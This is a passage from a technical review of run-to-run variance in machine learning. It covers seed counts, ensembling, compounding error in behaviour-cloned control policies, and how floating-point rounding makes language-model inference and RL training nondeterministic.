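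The factor of 2.77 assumes that σ is known. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which concerns repeated evaluations of a tool for interpreting language models, uses 3.93 when σ is estimated from five runs. This factor would raise the threshold in the example to 0.59 points.

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference d, a standard calculation requires about

15.7 × (σ/d)²

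seeds for each recipe. With σ = 0.15, a difference of 0.5 points takes two seeds and a difference of 0.1 takes 36. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) applied this kind of calculation to speech models. The number of seeds per configuration ranged from one to 94, depending on the fairness measure and the size of the difference. Because σ came from only six runs, the paper treats these numbers as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

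A larger test set can sometimes replace extra seeds. Most of the variance in Jordan's scores was coin-flip noise, which shrinks as the number of images grows. With ten times as many images, σ would fall to about 0.06 points, and detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about five seeds instead of 36. A larger test set doesn't replace seeds when the runs really differ in quality, as with BERT-large. A pilot study should therefore separate the two kinds of variance before the main experiment.

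The error bar that papers usually print reflects only the choice of test questions, so it can't replace repeated training. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between fine-tuning runs was about twice as large as that error bar. For Jordan's network, the variation between runs was 0.15 points and the error bar was 0.23, so neither figure can be inferred from the other.

In practice, comparisons usually use far fewer runs than these numbers call for. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that repeated seeds are uncommon in pre-training comparisons and cites two studies of models with 1 to 8 billion weights that used one run per method. Its own main comparisons use three seeds, on models of up to 3.1 billion weights. Three seeds were enough to show that one variant was worse than the baseline, because it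 did worse on every seed at all three training lengths. Another variant helped on some seeds and hurt on others, so the experiment could only rule out a large improvement.

### Averaging, ensembling and choosing a seed

Averaging scores over seeds gives a better estimate of how good a training recipe is, but it doesn't describe the single model that someone deploys. That model has to go through any important stress test itself. An average can also hide failed runs, so a report should list the score for every seed, or at least the range and the number of failures.

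Picking the best seed works only if the seeds differ in true quality. On CIFAR-10 it just fits the choice to the test set, but for BERT-large it can produce a better model if the chosen seed's advantage holds on fresh data. The same applies to choosing a seed by its stress-test result, and results on different stress tests are often only weakly related. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments on logical inference, the models that handled spelling errors best were not reliably the best at numerical reasoning.

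Ensembling reduces disagreement directly, and Summers and Dinneen measured by how much:

| Models in the ensemble | Disagreement between two such ensembles (%) | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.7 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.11 |

The computation needed for training grows with the number of models. A version that needs less collects five models from one run by repeatedly lowering the learning rate to zero and raising it again. It cut disagreement to 6.1 per cent. Averaging predictions over flipped and cropped copies of each image reduced it further to 4.6 per cent, but required more computation for every prediction.

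Other methods work directly on the predictions. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, correct outlying labels, repair local biases with validation data, and reconcile pairs of models that disagree in the same region. These steps reduced disagreement on several datasets and kept accuracy competitive. If the disagreement can't be removed, it may still be possible to flag the people it affects. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that a small set of models can estimate how much predictions for an individual conflict, if the set reflects variation in the data as well as in the model's parameters. Retraining with new seeds alone could miss part of the conflict.

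Runs can agree with one another and still be wrong if they all depend on the same shortcut, and an ensemble of them will depend on it too. If only some runs use the shortcut, averaging reduces its influence without removing it. D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommend testing explicitly for the behaviour an application requires and developing training methods that favour it, because more runs of an underspecified pipeline only show more clearly which behaviours it leaves undetermined.

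## Testing a learned policy in the loop it will control

In a closed loop, an error at one step changes the input at the next, whereas in a stress test the experimenter fixes the inputs in advance. For example, a robot that has drifted slightly to the left sees a slightly different scene, and its next movement depends on that scene.

Engineers often train such models by behaviour cloning. They record an expert (a person or a working controller) and train a network to predict the expert's action from the current state. The trained network is a policy, a rule that maps states to actions. The training loss measures its error one step at a time, on states that the expert visited, but users care about the rollout, in which the policy acts on its own for the whole horizon. If the rollout goes wrong by much more than the one-step loss suggests, the policy suffers from compounding error.

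### Two errors with the same loss

Suppose the state is a single number x, an action u changes it to x + u, and the expert keeps it constant by always choosing u = 0. One learner chooses u = 0.01x and another chooses u = −0.01x. Both have the same squared error, 0.0001x², at every state, so no amount of expert data can distinguish the two learners by this measure. Over 1,000 steps, the first learner multiplies the state by 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, while the second multiplies it by 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004.

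A single training update can move a policy across the boundary between stable and unstable. If minibatch noise changes the learner's coefficient from 0.002 to −0.002, the loss stays the same, but the state at the end of a rollout drops from 7.4 times its starting value to 0.14 times.

Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, proved a general version. They allow any error in the policy that is zero at the origin and has a slope of at most δ. For some smooth system and expert, the worst such error costs a reward of order

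H·(e^(cHδ) − 1)

over a horizon of H steps, where c is a constant, while the squared one-step error summed over the horizon is at most of order Hδ². With δ = 0.01 and H = 1,000, Hδ² is only 0.1, but Hδ is 10, and it sits in an exponent. Other errors of the same size bring the state closer to the origin than the expert would, as −0.01x does.

### Gradient variance amplification

The same researchers looked for this effect in simulated robots. Their main task was Walker2d, in which a two-legged figure earns reward for walking forward without falling. They trained an expert by reinforcement learning, removed its randomness, and recorded 1,000 walks of 1,000 steps each. They trained networks to imitate the expert, using 900 of the walks, and tested each checkpoint from the same 20 starting positions.

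The one-step loss fell smoothly, but the reward could change by more than half of its maximum between consecutive updates while the loss moved by less than 1 per cent of its range. Block and colleagues also took a fixed checkpoint and moved its weights in small steps along two minibatch gradients. Along these directions, the gain from weights to reward reached at least 20,000, compared with about 50 for the loss, and good and bad policies lay very close together. The researchers named the effect gradient variance amplification (GVA) because the feedback loop amplifies minibatch noise that barely affects the loss.

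The researchers tested 278 variations to find what caused the swings in reward. Lack of data was an unlikely cause, since the networks did not overfit, and the swings persisted when every training step used freshly recorded walks. The imitators were larger than the expert's network, so they could represent its behaviour. Changing the depth, width or type of network did not remove the swings, and more regularisation often made them worse. Methods that reduce gradient noise helped. The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest average reward in the middle half of training, as a share of the expert's reward, for a plain four-layer network and a transformer.

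| Change to the standard setup | Plain network | Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Fresh expert data at every step | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Dropout of 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Weight decay of 0.3 instead of 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Faster learning-rate decay (cubic instead of linear) | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Batches 16 times as large | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Exponential moving average of the weights | 0.03 | 0.10 |

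Each figure is the median of three runs, and the measure is noisy. For example, just doubling the batch size gave the plain network a gap of 0.44. But the result for the moving average is far too large and consistent to be noise. It appeared for nearly every architecture and was weak only for the narrowest plain networks, which were also the worst at imitating the expert.

The swings usually did little damage to the final policy. Under the standard schedule, which lowers the learning rate to zero, all but the smallest network finished within a few per cent of the expert's reward. GVA matters more to someone who stops early, picks a checkpoint from the middle of a run, keeps the learning rate high or has few demonstrations. With 500 demonstrations and a constant learning rate, the transformer finished at 60 per cent of the expert's reward and its moving average at 97 per cent.

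Severity also depends on the task. Swings were large for a one-legged hopper, small for a four-legged ant and almost absent for a humanoid, even though the humanoid has many more joints. Daniel Pfrommer, who checked the effect independently, found it benign for a simulated quadcopter and stronger for diffusion models that imitate an expert pushing a block. So a user has to measure GVA on the task at hand. A good way to do this is to follow the design of the Walker2d experiment, which means saving every checkpoint in a short window of training, rolling each one out for the full horizon from the same starting states, and comparing the range of rewards with the range of losses. Ten-step rollouts would have missed most of the effect, since in the example above even an error of 1 per cent per step changes the state by only about 10 per cent over ten steps.

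### A cliff in the reward

The one-number example explains how a small error grows, but its final state still varies smoothly with the coefficient. Block and colleagues found no GVA in simulations of linear systems on the border of stability, but they did find it after adding a cliff, a point beyond which the reward collapses. A walker has such a cliff because it falls if it leans slightly too far.

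Their model of the cliff has a single weight. The training loss is ½d², where d is the distance from the best weight. The reward is −d² when d is at most ε and −C beyond that, with C much larger than ε². If the gradient noise has variance 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and the cliff is at ε = 0.1, the variance formula for additive noise shows that the weight settles to a standard deviation of 0.23. About two thirds of checkpoints are then over the cliff, although the average loss is only 0.026.

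An exponential moving average (EMA) keeps a second copy of the weights and updates it at every step:

average ← (1 − γ)·average + γ·latest weights

With γ = 0.001, the standard deviation of the average is 0.022, so the cliff is 4.5 standard deviations away and only about seven in a million averaged checkpoints are over it. Averaging doesn't change the training run, so the weights keep jumping back and forth across the cliff while their average stays near the middle.

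Lowering the learning rate to 0.001 would give the same spread in this model. Block and colleagues also prove that averaging doesn't help when the learning rate already follows the best schedule for a convex loss. The support for EMA therefore comes from experiments with deep networks, where training with a high learning rate makes faster progress and often finds better features. A larger batch takes more computation per step, while EMA needs only the memory for the second copy.

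EMA has to be set up carefully. Block and colleagues recommend starting the average after an initial period, updating it at every step, and reducing γ during training. When they updated it only once every 50 steps, the plain network finished at 41 per cent of the expert's reward. They report that EMA never made a policy substantially worse. That is fair, although in a running cheetah task that the networks never learned well, the final reward was 0.54 with EMA and 0.60 without it.

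### Consecutive checkpoints that write different stories

A language model also works in a closed loop, because each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next. Block and colleagues trained a transformer with 270 million weights on TinyStories, simple children's stories written by larger models. At three stages of training, they saved 100 consecutive checkpoints. Each checkpoint completed the openings of 1,000 stories, cut at four different lengths, by always choosing the most likely next token. They then counted how often two consecutive checkpoints completed the same opening differently.

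| Training step | Latest weights | EMA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 5,000 | 89.2% | 4.9% |
| From 10,000 | 76.5% | 2.3% |
| From 15,000 | 53.0% | 1.1% |

The validation loss hardly changed from one checkpoint to the next. But these percentages are weaker evidence of harm than the walker's falls. A completion counts as different if a single token changes, and two different stories may be equally good. Rounding errors alone can also make generated text diverge, even when the weights are unchanged. The similarity in the EMA column is partly automatic, because each update moves the average only a small fraction of the way to the latest weights. Consecutive averages would be similar even if they were bad. The validation loss is better evidence that averaging helps. The best TinyStories model with EMA had a perplexity of 2.21, compared with 2.31 without it. On Wikipedia the gain was smaller, from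 9.54 to 9.39.

### An average without the lag

An average of past weights includes old ones, so it lags behind a run that is still making progress. Block and Zhang (2025), in *EMA Without the Lag*, found a way to correct this. Take a direction with curvature λ and let the weight w move towards a minimum at μ. Each step of gradient descent adds ηλ(μ − w), apart from noise. Adding up T steps and solving for μ gives

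μ ≈ average of the weights + (latest weight − first weight) / (ηλT)

For example, if the weight starts at 0, the minimum is at 1, η = 0.01 and λ = 1, then after 200 steps the latest weight is 0.866 and the average is 0.567. Adding the correction, 0.866/2 = 0.433, to the average gives exactly 1. With noise the estimate is no longer exact, but Block and Zhang prove that no unbiased estimate has a smaller expected squared error in the continuous-time version of this model.

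The formula needs the curvature, which takes a lot of computation for a large network. The practical method, BEMA, replaces the factor 1/(ηλT) with a simple function that shrinks over time. In fine-tuning experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, averaging the weights with either BEMA or ordinary EMA gave better scores than using the latest weights on a reading test and a mathematics test, and BEMA reached good scores sooner. This supports the claim that gradient noise harms fine-tuned language models, where small datasets often force small batches.

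### Two systems that look the same

EMA works when the weights scatter around a good policy. But Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the demonstrations may not contain enough information to find one, even when everything about the system looks safe.

They assume a very strong kind of stability, which combines incremental stability with input-to-state stability (ISS). If two copies of the system start in different states and receive different actions, the effect of each difference on the gap between them must shrink exponentially with time. They require this of the system both on its own (open-loop stability) and under the expert's control. Even so, a learner's small errors may not fade away, because they depend on the state, which depends on earlier errors. The learner and the system together form a new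 loop, and neither assumption guarantees that this loop is stable.

The proof centers on a pair of systems. The state has two parts, x and y, and the policy adds u to x and v to y.

| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next x | 1.2x + 0.3y + u | −0.95x + 0.3y + u |
| Next y | −0.3x + 0.6y + v | 0.6y + v |
| Expert's u | −1.2x − 0.3y | 0.95x − 0.3y |
| Expert's v | 0.3x | 0 |

Under its own expert, each system sends x to zero at once and shrinks y by 40 per cent per step. If every demonstration starts with x = 0, the recordings from A and B are identical. They show that u should be −0.3y when x is zero, but not what u should be when x is nonzero.

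A smooth policy is close to linear near the origin, so the learner's action there is roughly u = ax − 0.3y for some number a. The next x is then (1.2 + a)x in system A and (−0.95 + a)x in system B. System A is stable only if a is between −2.2 and −0.2, and system B only if a is between −0.05 and 1.95, so no value of a stabilises both. With the best compromise, a = −0.125, an error in x grows by 7.5 per cent per step in either system, or by a factor of about 1,400 over 100 steps.

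Both systems are stable when the controller does nothing. In system A, x would grow by 20 per cent per step on its own, but a positive x pushes y down, and a negative y pulls x back through the term 0.3y. The expert's action −0.3y cancels this term, which is harmless for the expert because it also corrects x directly. A learner that copies the cancellation without the correction removes the feedback that kept x from growing. Doing nothing avoids this but doesn't solve the imitation problem, because it gets the action wrong by 0.3y on every demonstration.

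Linear policies are easy to copy exactly, so the full construction needs a source of initial error. In half of the demonstrations, the system starts in a separate region where the expert's action is a complicated function of the state. The expert brings the state exactly to zero in one step, but the learner misses slightly in the x direction, and the error grows from there.

If ε is the one-step error that a good algorithm can reach with the available demonstrations, then for some system in the family the rollout error is at least of order 1.05^H·ε, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. For a rollout of H = 200 steps, 1.05^H is about 17,000. The result holds for every algorithm that learns only from the demonstrations and returns a smooth, deterministic policy whose action depends only on the current state. It also holds if the policy adds noise that doesn't depend on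 the state, or if its weights are an EMA, since averaging the weights produces another policy of the same kind. Averaging may therefore help diagnose a failed rollout test. If it steadies the reward at a high level, gradient noise was probably the problem. If the averaged policy also fails, the demonstrations may not determine how to recover from errors.

When the system is unstable without control, the lower bound grows as 2^H and covers every algorithm and every kind of policy, including random policies and those with memory, if the state has enough dimensions. In both cases the result depends on the learner not knowing the system, because someone who knew the equations could consider only policies that stabilise it.

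Simchowitz and colleagues trained policies on a stable system built this way. The rollout error of ordinary behaviour cloning rose during training while its validation loss fell. Random actions and zero actions had larger errors at first, but those errors stopped growing and ended up smaller than the cloned policy's. This system is a worst case, and the theorem doesn't show how often real robots resemble it. The theorem does support the conclusion Block and colleagues had reached by experiment, that the danger comes from the loop between the system and an imperfect policy, and can arise even when the system itself is stable.

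### Why discrete actions behave better

When a policy chooses from a finite list of actions, such as the moves in a board game, it can choose exactly the expert's action. If it picks a different one with probability one in a million at each state the expert visits, the chance of any departure in 1,000 steps is at most 0.1 per cent. Even if any departure loses all the reward, the expected loss is at most 0.1 per cent of the total.

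This argument fails for continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues show that n examples can be enough to learn a function to within about 1/n but leave no chance of matching it exactly at a new point. The policy is then slightly wrong at every step, and each error enters the loop.

For the discrete case, *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) cites a bound that Foster and colleagues proved in 2024. If the expert is deterministic and the set of candidate policies is finite, a policy trained on n demonstrations with the log loss (the usual loss for language models) earns at most about H·log(number of policies)/n less reward than the expert, where H is the horizon. The total reward can also grow in proportion to H, so the share of reward lost need not grow with the horizon. The bound is compatible with the TinyStories result because it limits only the lost reward,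 and two models can satisfy it while producing different text.

Rounding continuous actions to a grid doesn't automatically bring these benefits. Rounding adds an error at every step, and Simchowitz and colleagues point out that this error can also compound exponentially. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* therefore studies how to discretise the actions while limiting that error.

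### Acting without looking

Robots often use action chunking, in which the policy observes the state once, plans several actions and carries them all out before observing the state again. In the pair of systems above, the learner's feedback causes the instability, even though control engineers usually rely on feedback to correct errors and so advise against chunking.

Suppose that the true system is A and the learner has settled on the expert for B. If it acts one step at a time, it multiplies an error in x by 1.2 + 0.95 = 2.15 at every step. If it instead commits to chunks of 40 actions, it plans each chunk using B's dynamics. Under those dynamics, one correction of 0.95x would bring x to zero, so the chunk includes no further correction for x. The first action makes the error worse, but system A is stable on its own, so the error eventually decays. By the end of the chunk, x is 0.43 times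 its initial value, and every further chunk shrinks it again. Chunks of 30 are just long enough to shrink the error. With chunks of eight, the error still grows, but by about 15 per cent per step instead of 115.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) gives a general guarantee. If the chunks are long enough, the squared rollout error is at most a constant times the squared one-step error, whatever the horizon. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the system's stability constants. The two main conditions are that the true system is stable in open loop and that the planned actions would stabilise some system, though not necessarily the true one. The learner in the example meets both. For a real network, the second condition must be assumed, because training doesn't enforce it.

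The theory also predicts that the robot must not only plan several actions but carry them out without using new observations. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool. Executing slightly longer chunks of actions raised the success rate sharply, while the number of actions the network learned to predict mattered much less. The task suits chunking because the policy outputs target positions for the robot's hand and a fast low-level controller tracks them, which makes the loop from target to position stable. Chunking severely hurt performance on the simulated cheetah, which has no such controller.

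### Demonstrations that include mistakes

If the system is unstable, the fix requires different training data. In the pair of systems, a single demonstration with nonzero x would show which expert the learner should copy. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that with sufficiently spread-out demonstrations, the rollout error of ordinary behaviour cloning grows only in proportion to the horizon, even if the system is unstable on its own. For this to hold, the expert's states must have a smooth probability density that covers the space well, the policies must be smooth, the expert must stabilise the system, and the one-step error must be small enough.

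Experts rarely produce such data unprompted, because a good expert stays close to its intended path. Zhang and colleagues get it by adding random noise to the expert's actions while recording, so that the expert has to correct the resulting errors. Their guarantee bounds the squared rollout error by a constant times the horizon times the squared one-step error on the recorded data, divided by the noise variance. It requires a smooth system and policy, an expert that stabilises the system, and noise below a limit set by the smoothness. The noise need not reach every state, because it enters the system through the actions, as a learner's mistakes do, and so pushes the system hardest in the directions where those mistakes would grow fastest.

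The demonstrations must record the action the expert intended, without the added noise. When the noisy actions were used as labels, the cheetah's performance collapsed at high noise levels, whereas with clean labels it improved. Some demonstrations should also be free of noise, because the noisy ones drift away from the expert's normal path and a policy trained only on them can have a permanent error.

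This kind of noise differs from ordinary data augmentation, which adds noise to the recorded states afterwards and leaves the actions unchanged. Augmented data therefore don't include the expert's response to the altered state. Block and colleagues found that augmentation did not remove the walker's swings and, at higher noise levels, also lowered its reward.

Two older remedies need the expert to be available for repeated rounds. In DAgger, from 2011, the learner controls the system, the expert labels the states it reaches with the correct actions, and the learner trains again on the enlarged dataset. DART, from 2017, shapes the noise in the expert's actions to resemble the learner's errors. In an informal trial, Block and colleagues found that even a small amount of DART seemed to reduce GVA considerably. On the cheetah, Zhang and colleagues matched both methods with noisy demonstrations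 collected once, before any training. On the humanoid, DAgger and DART sometimes did worse than this approach. The researchers do not settle how much repeated interaction helps, and they caution that uniform noise may not suit robots that do very delicate work.

### Diffusion policies

A diffusion policy generates an action by starting from random numbers and refining them in several steps. On the system that Simchowitz and colleagues built, it did better than ordinary behaviour cloning, and chunking improved it further. One possible reason, based on their theory, is that the policy's randomness can depend on the state.

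Suppose that x is multiplied by either 1.1 or −1.1 at each step, and that the learner doesn't know which. It can toss a coin and choose u = 1.1x or u = −1.1x. Half the time, this cancels the error completely. Otherwise it multiplies the error by 2.2. A run that keeps losing the toss goes far wrong, but such runs quickly become rare. If an error can cost at most 1, an initial error of one millionth has an expected cost that never exceeds about five millionths. Any smooth deterministic policy would let the error grow exponentially for one of the two signs. (Alternating between the two actions also works and needs no randomness, but it does need a clock.)

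On standard robot tasks, the advantage of such policies seems to have another source. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared flow policies, close relatives of diffusion policies, with ordinary regression on 28 benchmarks, using the same network architectures for both. The flow policies were more than 5 per cent better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that demand high precision. Randomness in their starting numbers made little difference. On the tool-hanging task, they succeeded 80 per cent of the time with random starting numbers and 78 per cent with all of them set to zero.

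A common explanation for the advantage is that people solve the same task in several ways, and regression averages these into an action that nobody would take. Pan and colleagues tested this on the tool-hanging task by replacing the human demonstrations with those of a deterministic policy. The flow policy's lead shrank from 20 percentage points to 8, so variety in the human data may explain part of the lead but not all of it. They attribute the remaining benefit to refining the action in steps, each with its own training target, combined with noise during training. A policy with two such steps and no randomness when run performed about as well as the flow policies. Architecture and action-chunk length affected success more than the choice between a generative policy and regression.

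## Tracing rounding errors through language models

A language model also works in a closed loop when it writes text, and rounding errors in computer arithmetic perturb it at every step without an experimenter's intervention. During supervised training, these errors usually lead to a different network with about the same accuracy. In a finished model, most of them don't affect the text, but a few change it completely. They do the most damage in reinforcement learning, where the model trains on text it has just written.

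### Why one request depends on the others

Computers keep a fixed number of significant digits and round after every operation. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The sum depends on the order of the additions. Real formats round in binary, with the same effect. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, keeps only two or three decimal digits, compared with about seven for 32-bit numbers and 16 for 64-bit. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports 102 different sums of the same eight numbers, added in different orders.

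A language model turns an input into next-token probabilities in a computation called a forward pass. Thinking Machines Lab points out that in a typical forward pass, the order of a sum doesn't depend on which of the graphics processor's cores finishes first, although this is a popular explanation for varying outputs. If the same batch of requests goes through twice, the results agree to the last bit. The order can depend on which core finishes first when a program computes gradients.

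A server processes requests from many users together in batches of varying size. In a large batch, each core can compute whole sums. In a small one, some cores would otherwise sit idle, so the program splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial results, which changes the order of addition. The answer to one request can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. A different processor or software version can also change the order.

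The remedy is to use batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the processor, and a batch-invariant one adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Batch-invariant kernels are slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, an 8-billion-weight model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with the usual kernels and 42 seconds with batch-invariant ones. In *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), LMSYS reduced the average slowdown from about 62 to 34 per cent, but still recommended the kernels mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

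*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* notes that even with batch-invariant kernels, outputs can change with the number of processors that share a model, because that number determines how the sums are split.

### Through the layers

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, followed tiny perturbations through two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They changed the input embedding (the list of numbers that represents the input) and measured the effect on the final hidden state, from which the model computes its next-token probabilities. The early layers either rapidly amplified a tiny perturbation or eliminated it. The researchers distinguish three regimes, depending on the size of the perturbation.

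| Regime | Perturbation in 32-bit arithmetic | Effect on the final hidden state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | Below about 10⁻¹⁰ | None, to the last bit |
| Chaotic | Just above that threshold | Rounding errors dominate, and the gain is similar in all directions |
| Signal-dominated | Much larger, such as 0.1 | The gain depends on direction, as the model's derivatives predict |

The constant regime exists because rounding removes very small changes. Near 0.01, for example, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ apart, so adding 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.01 leaves it unchanged. Once a perturbation is large enough to change a stored number, later operations may round differently, and the resulting errors can be larger than the original perturbation.

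In Llama, the threshold averaged 9 × 10⁻¹¹ over 4,096 directions. It was about the same in directions where the model responds strongly to larger changes and in those where it hardly responds. Within one plane, it ranged from 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ to 7.0 × 10⁻¹¹ depending on the angle. The same pattern appeared in BF16 at larger perturbations and in 64-bit arithmetic at much smaller ones. Islam and colleagues give numerical thresholds only for 32-bit.

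The reported gains, some above a million, do not carry over to larger perturbations. If a step of 10⁻¹⁰ changes the rounding and the output jumps by 10⁻⁴, the gain is a million, but a step of 10⁻² would not make the output jump by 10,000. For the prompt studied most closely, the model's derivatives imply a gain of at most 615. A single measurement with a small perturbation gave more than 900, and averaging over 100 slightly different inputs brought it down to about 600. So the excess came from rounding, not from the function the model computes. The forward pass also ends after a fixed number of layers, so "chaotic" here doesn't mean sustained exponential separation.

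These jumps rarely change the next token. In three of the four combinations of model and question set, the average lead of the top token over the runner-up stayed the same to four decimal places. The researchers also constructed an input with the top two tokens almost exactly tied, then moved it around a fine grid, by at most 10⁻⁸ along each axis. About 16 per cent of neighbouring grid points had different top tokens.

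Training changes how strongly the layers amplify errors. Farid measured this in saved checkpoints of two small Pythia language models, with 6 and 12 layers. The factor for each layer is the growth of a small perturbation in the direction where it grows most, divided by the growth of the hidden state. Over training, the typical factor rose from 2.1 to about 10 in the smaller model and from 1.8 to about 9 in the larger. The stretching of the whole stack, expressed as a factor per layer, changed much less, from 2.4 to about 3 in the smaller model and from 1.6 to 1.8 in the larger.

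Both can be true because the direction that one layer stretches most is seldom the direction the next layer stretches most, and these directions became less aligned during training. In the trained 12-layer model, multiplying the largest gains of the separate layers gives more than ten trillion, but the measured total gain was about 1,000. Excess sharpness overestimated the growth of errors during training for a similar reason. Farid used only eight prompts of 16 tokens each, so it is an open question whether large models behave the same way.

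### From numbers to words

After the last layer, the model has a score for every possible next token, and the program chooses one. This choice erases most small errors. Suppose the program always takes the highest score, which is called greedy decoding, and the two leading tokens score 5.0 and 4.2. A rounding error of 0.01 can't change which token is chosen, so the next input token is the same as it would have been without the error. Small differences do remain in the model's stored results for earlier tokens.

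If the scores are 5.000 and 4.995, the same error can reverse the ranking of the two tokens. The inputs to the next step then differ by a whole token. At an exact tie, any error can decide which token wins, so the gain grows without limit as the error shrinks. Random sampling works similarly if both runs use the same random numbers, since rounding can move the boundary between two tokens past the number drawn.

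Rare swaps add up over a long text. If rounding swaps one token in 1,000 on average, a 1,000-token answer has a 37 per cent chance of being unchanged. Thinking Machines Lab asked a 235-billion-weight Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with greedy decoding, and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. The outputs of consecutive TinyStories checkpoints diverged in much the same way, but because of a weight update instead of a rounding error.

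None of this establishes chaos, because small errors usually have no effect and occasionally change a token outright, instead of growing gradually. Farid notes that nobody has measured a Lyapunov exponent for ordinary text generation.

### Feeding back an average of tokens

Some newer methods feed back the average of all token embeddings, weighted by the model's probabilities, instead of choosing one token. Small errors can therefore pass from one step to the next. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) studied this loop in models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

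An example with two tokens shows when errors grow. Let their embeddings be the numbers 0 and 1, so that the average is just the probability p of the second token. If g is the difference between their scores and T is the sampling temperature, then

p = 1/(1 + e^(−g/T))

and a small error in g changes p by p(1 − p)/T times as much. At T = 0.1, this factor is 2.5 when the tokens are tied and 0.009 when g is 0.7. At T = 10, it never exceeds 0.025. Errors therefore grow most easily when tokens compete and the temperature isn't too high. The rest of the network supplies a further gain, which can be larger or smaller than 1. In four sweeps of temperature alone, Jones found chaos only between temperatures of about 0.6 and 1.9, with stretches of periodic behaviour in between.

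To test the effect of rounding, Jones ran the 0.5-billion-weight model twice from the same start, changing only how the program grouped the runs into batches. The test covered 192 chaotic settings and 192 periodic ones, in which the model repeats a short loop of text. In 64-bit arithmetic, 190 of the chaotic pairs drifted more than 1 per cent apart, while 182 of the periodic pairs stayed within 1 per cent for all 1,500 steps. The most likely token eventually differed between the two runs in 173 chaotic settings but only 7 periodic ones. The pairs separated at roughly the times calculated from their Lyapunov exponents. With an exponent of 0.3, an error of 10⁻¹⁶ reaches 1 per cent after about 107 steps. Control runs with identical matrix shapes stayed identical to the last bit.

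In BF16, a commonly used precision, a single rounding can introduce an error of 0.4 per cent. Nearly all the BF16 pairs separated within one or two steps, including the periodic ones, so knowing that a loop is periodic is little help in predicting whether a BF16 run is reproducible.

How often the batch layout changed a model's answers depended on the temperature. Jones gave two models 96 two-digit addition problems, using a short reasoning procedure based on averaged tokens. Each problem ran once alone and once in a batch with three others. At temperatures where the procedure worked badly, the batch layout changed 56 per cent of the 0.5-billion-weight model's answers and 55 per cent of the 7-billion-weight model's. At a temperature of about 2.5, the models answered 90 and 96 of the 96 problems correctly, and the batch layout changed none of their answers.

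A follow-up test on new additions showed that the loop caused most of the changed answers. Before every step, Jones replaced the model's stored results and scores with those from a reference run, so that rounding differences couldn't carry over. The share of changed answers fell from 47 to 0.8 per cent in the smaller model and from 41 per cent to zero in the larger.

Like ordinary sampling, the chaos experiments fed a model's output back to it, but they used a fixed prompt and only one fed-back position, while ordinary text grows with every token. Ordinary sampling also chooses a token at each step, which removes most small errors. Jones looked for a connection between the two by having a model multiply two-digit numbers with ordinary sampling. Accuracy was 7.1 points lower on prompts whose continuous loop was chaotic, but the gap disappeared after adjusting for problem difficulty.

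Batch layout can still matter in ordinary sampling. In three reasoning models, it changed 10 to 22 per cent of sampled answers to school mathematics problems. All of these changes occurred on problems where at least one run reached its length limit, and none of the 477 answers that finished within the limit in both layouts changed. Continuous feedback thus demonstrates well how rounding errors can grow, but its exponents don't apply to ordinary chat or reasoning.

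### When two programs disagree about the same token

So far the weights have stayed fixed, but reinforcement learning updates them using text the model generates. The model writes several answers to a problem, a checker scores them, and training raises the probability of the tokens in the better answers. Most systems use two programs, a fast one that generates the text and another that computes the gradients. Both load the same weights, but their kernels add numbers in different orders, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

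The average disagreement is small. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) measured it in a related method, where a student model learns from a teacher's assessment of the student's own text. With a standard generator in BF16, the log-probabilities differed by an average of 0.0008 per token, weighted by how often the generator picks each token. Over a 1,000-token answer this adds up to 0.8, or a factor of about 2.2 in the probability of the whole answer.

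A small disagreement can bias the update. Suppose two tokens are equally good continuations of an answer that is already certain to be correct, so both receive an advantage of 1. (The advantage is how much better an answer scored than the average for its problem.) Let a weight w set the first token's probability p, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). When the generator picks the first token, the trainer pushes w up by 1 − p, and when it picks the second, the trainer pushes w down by p. If both programs use p = 0.50, the pushes cancel on average. But if the generator picks the first token with probability 0.51, the average push is

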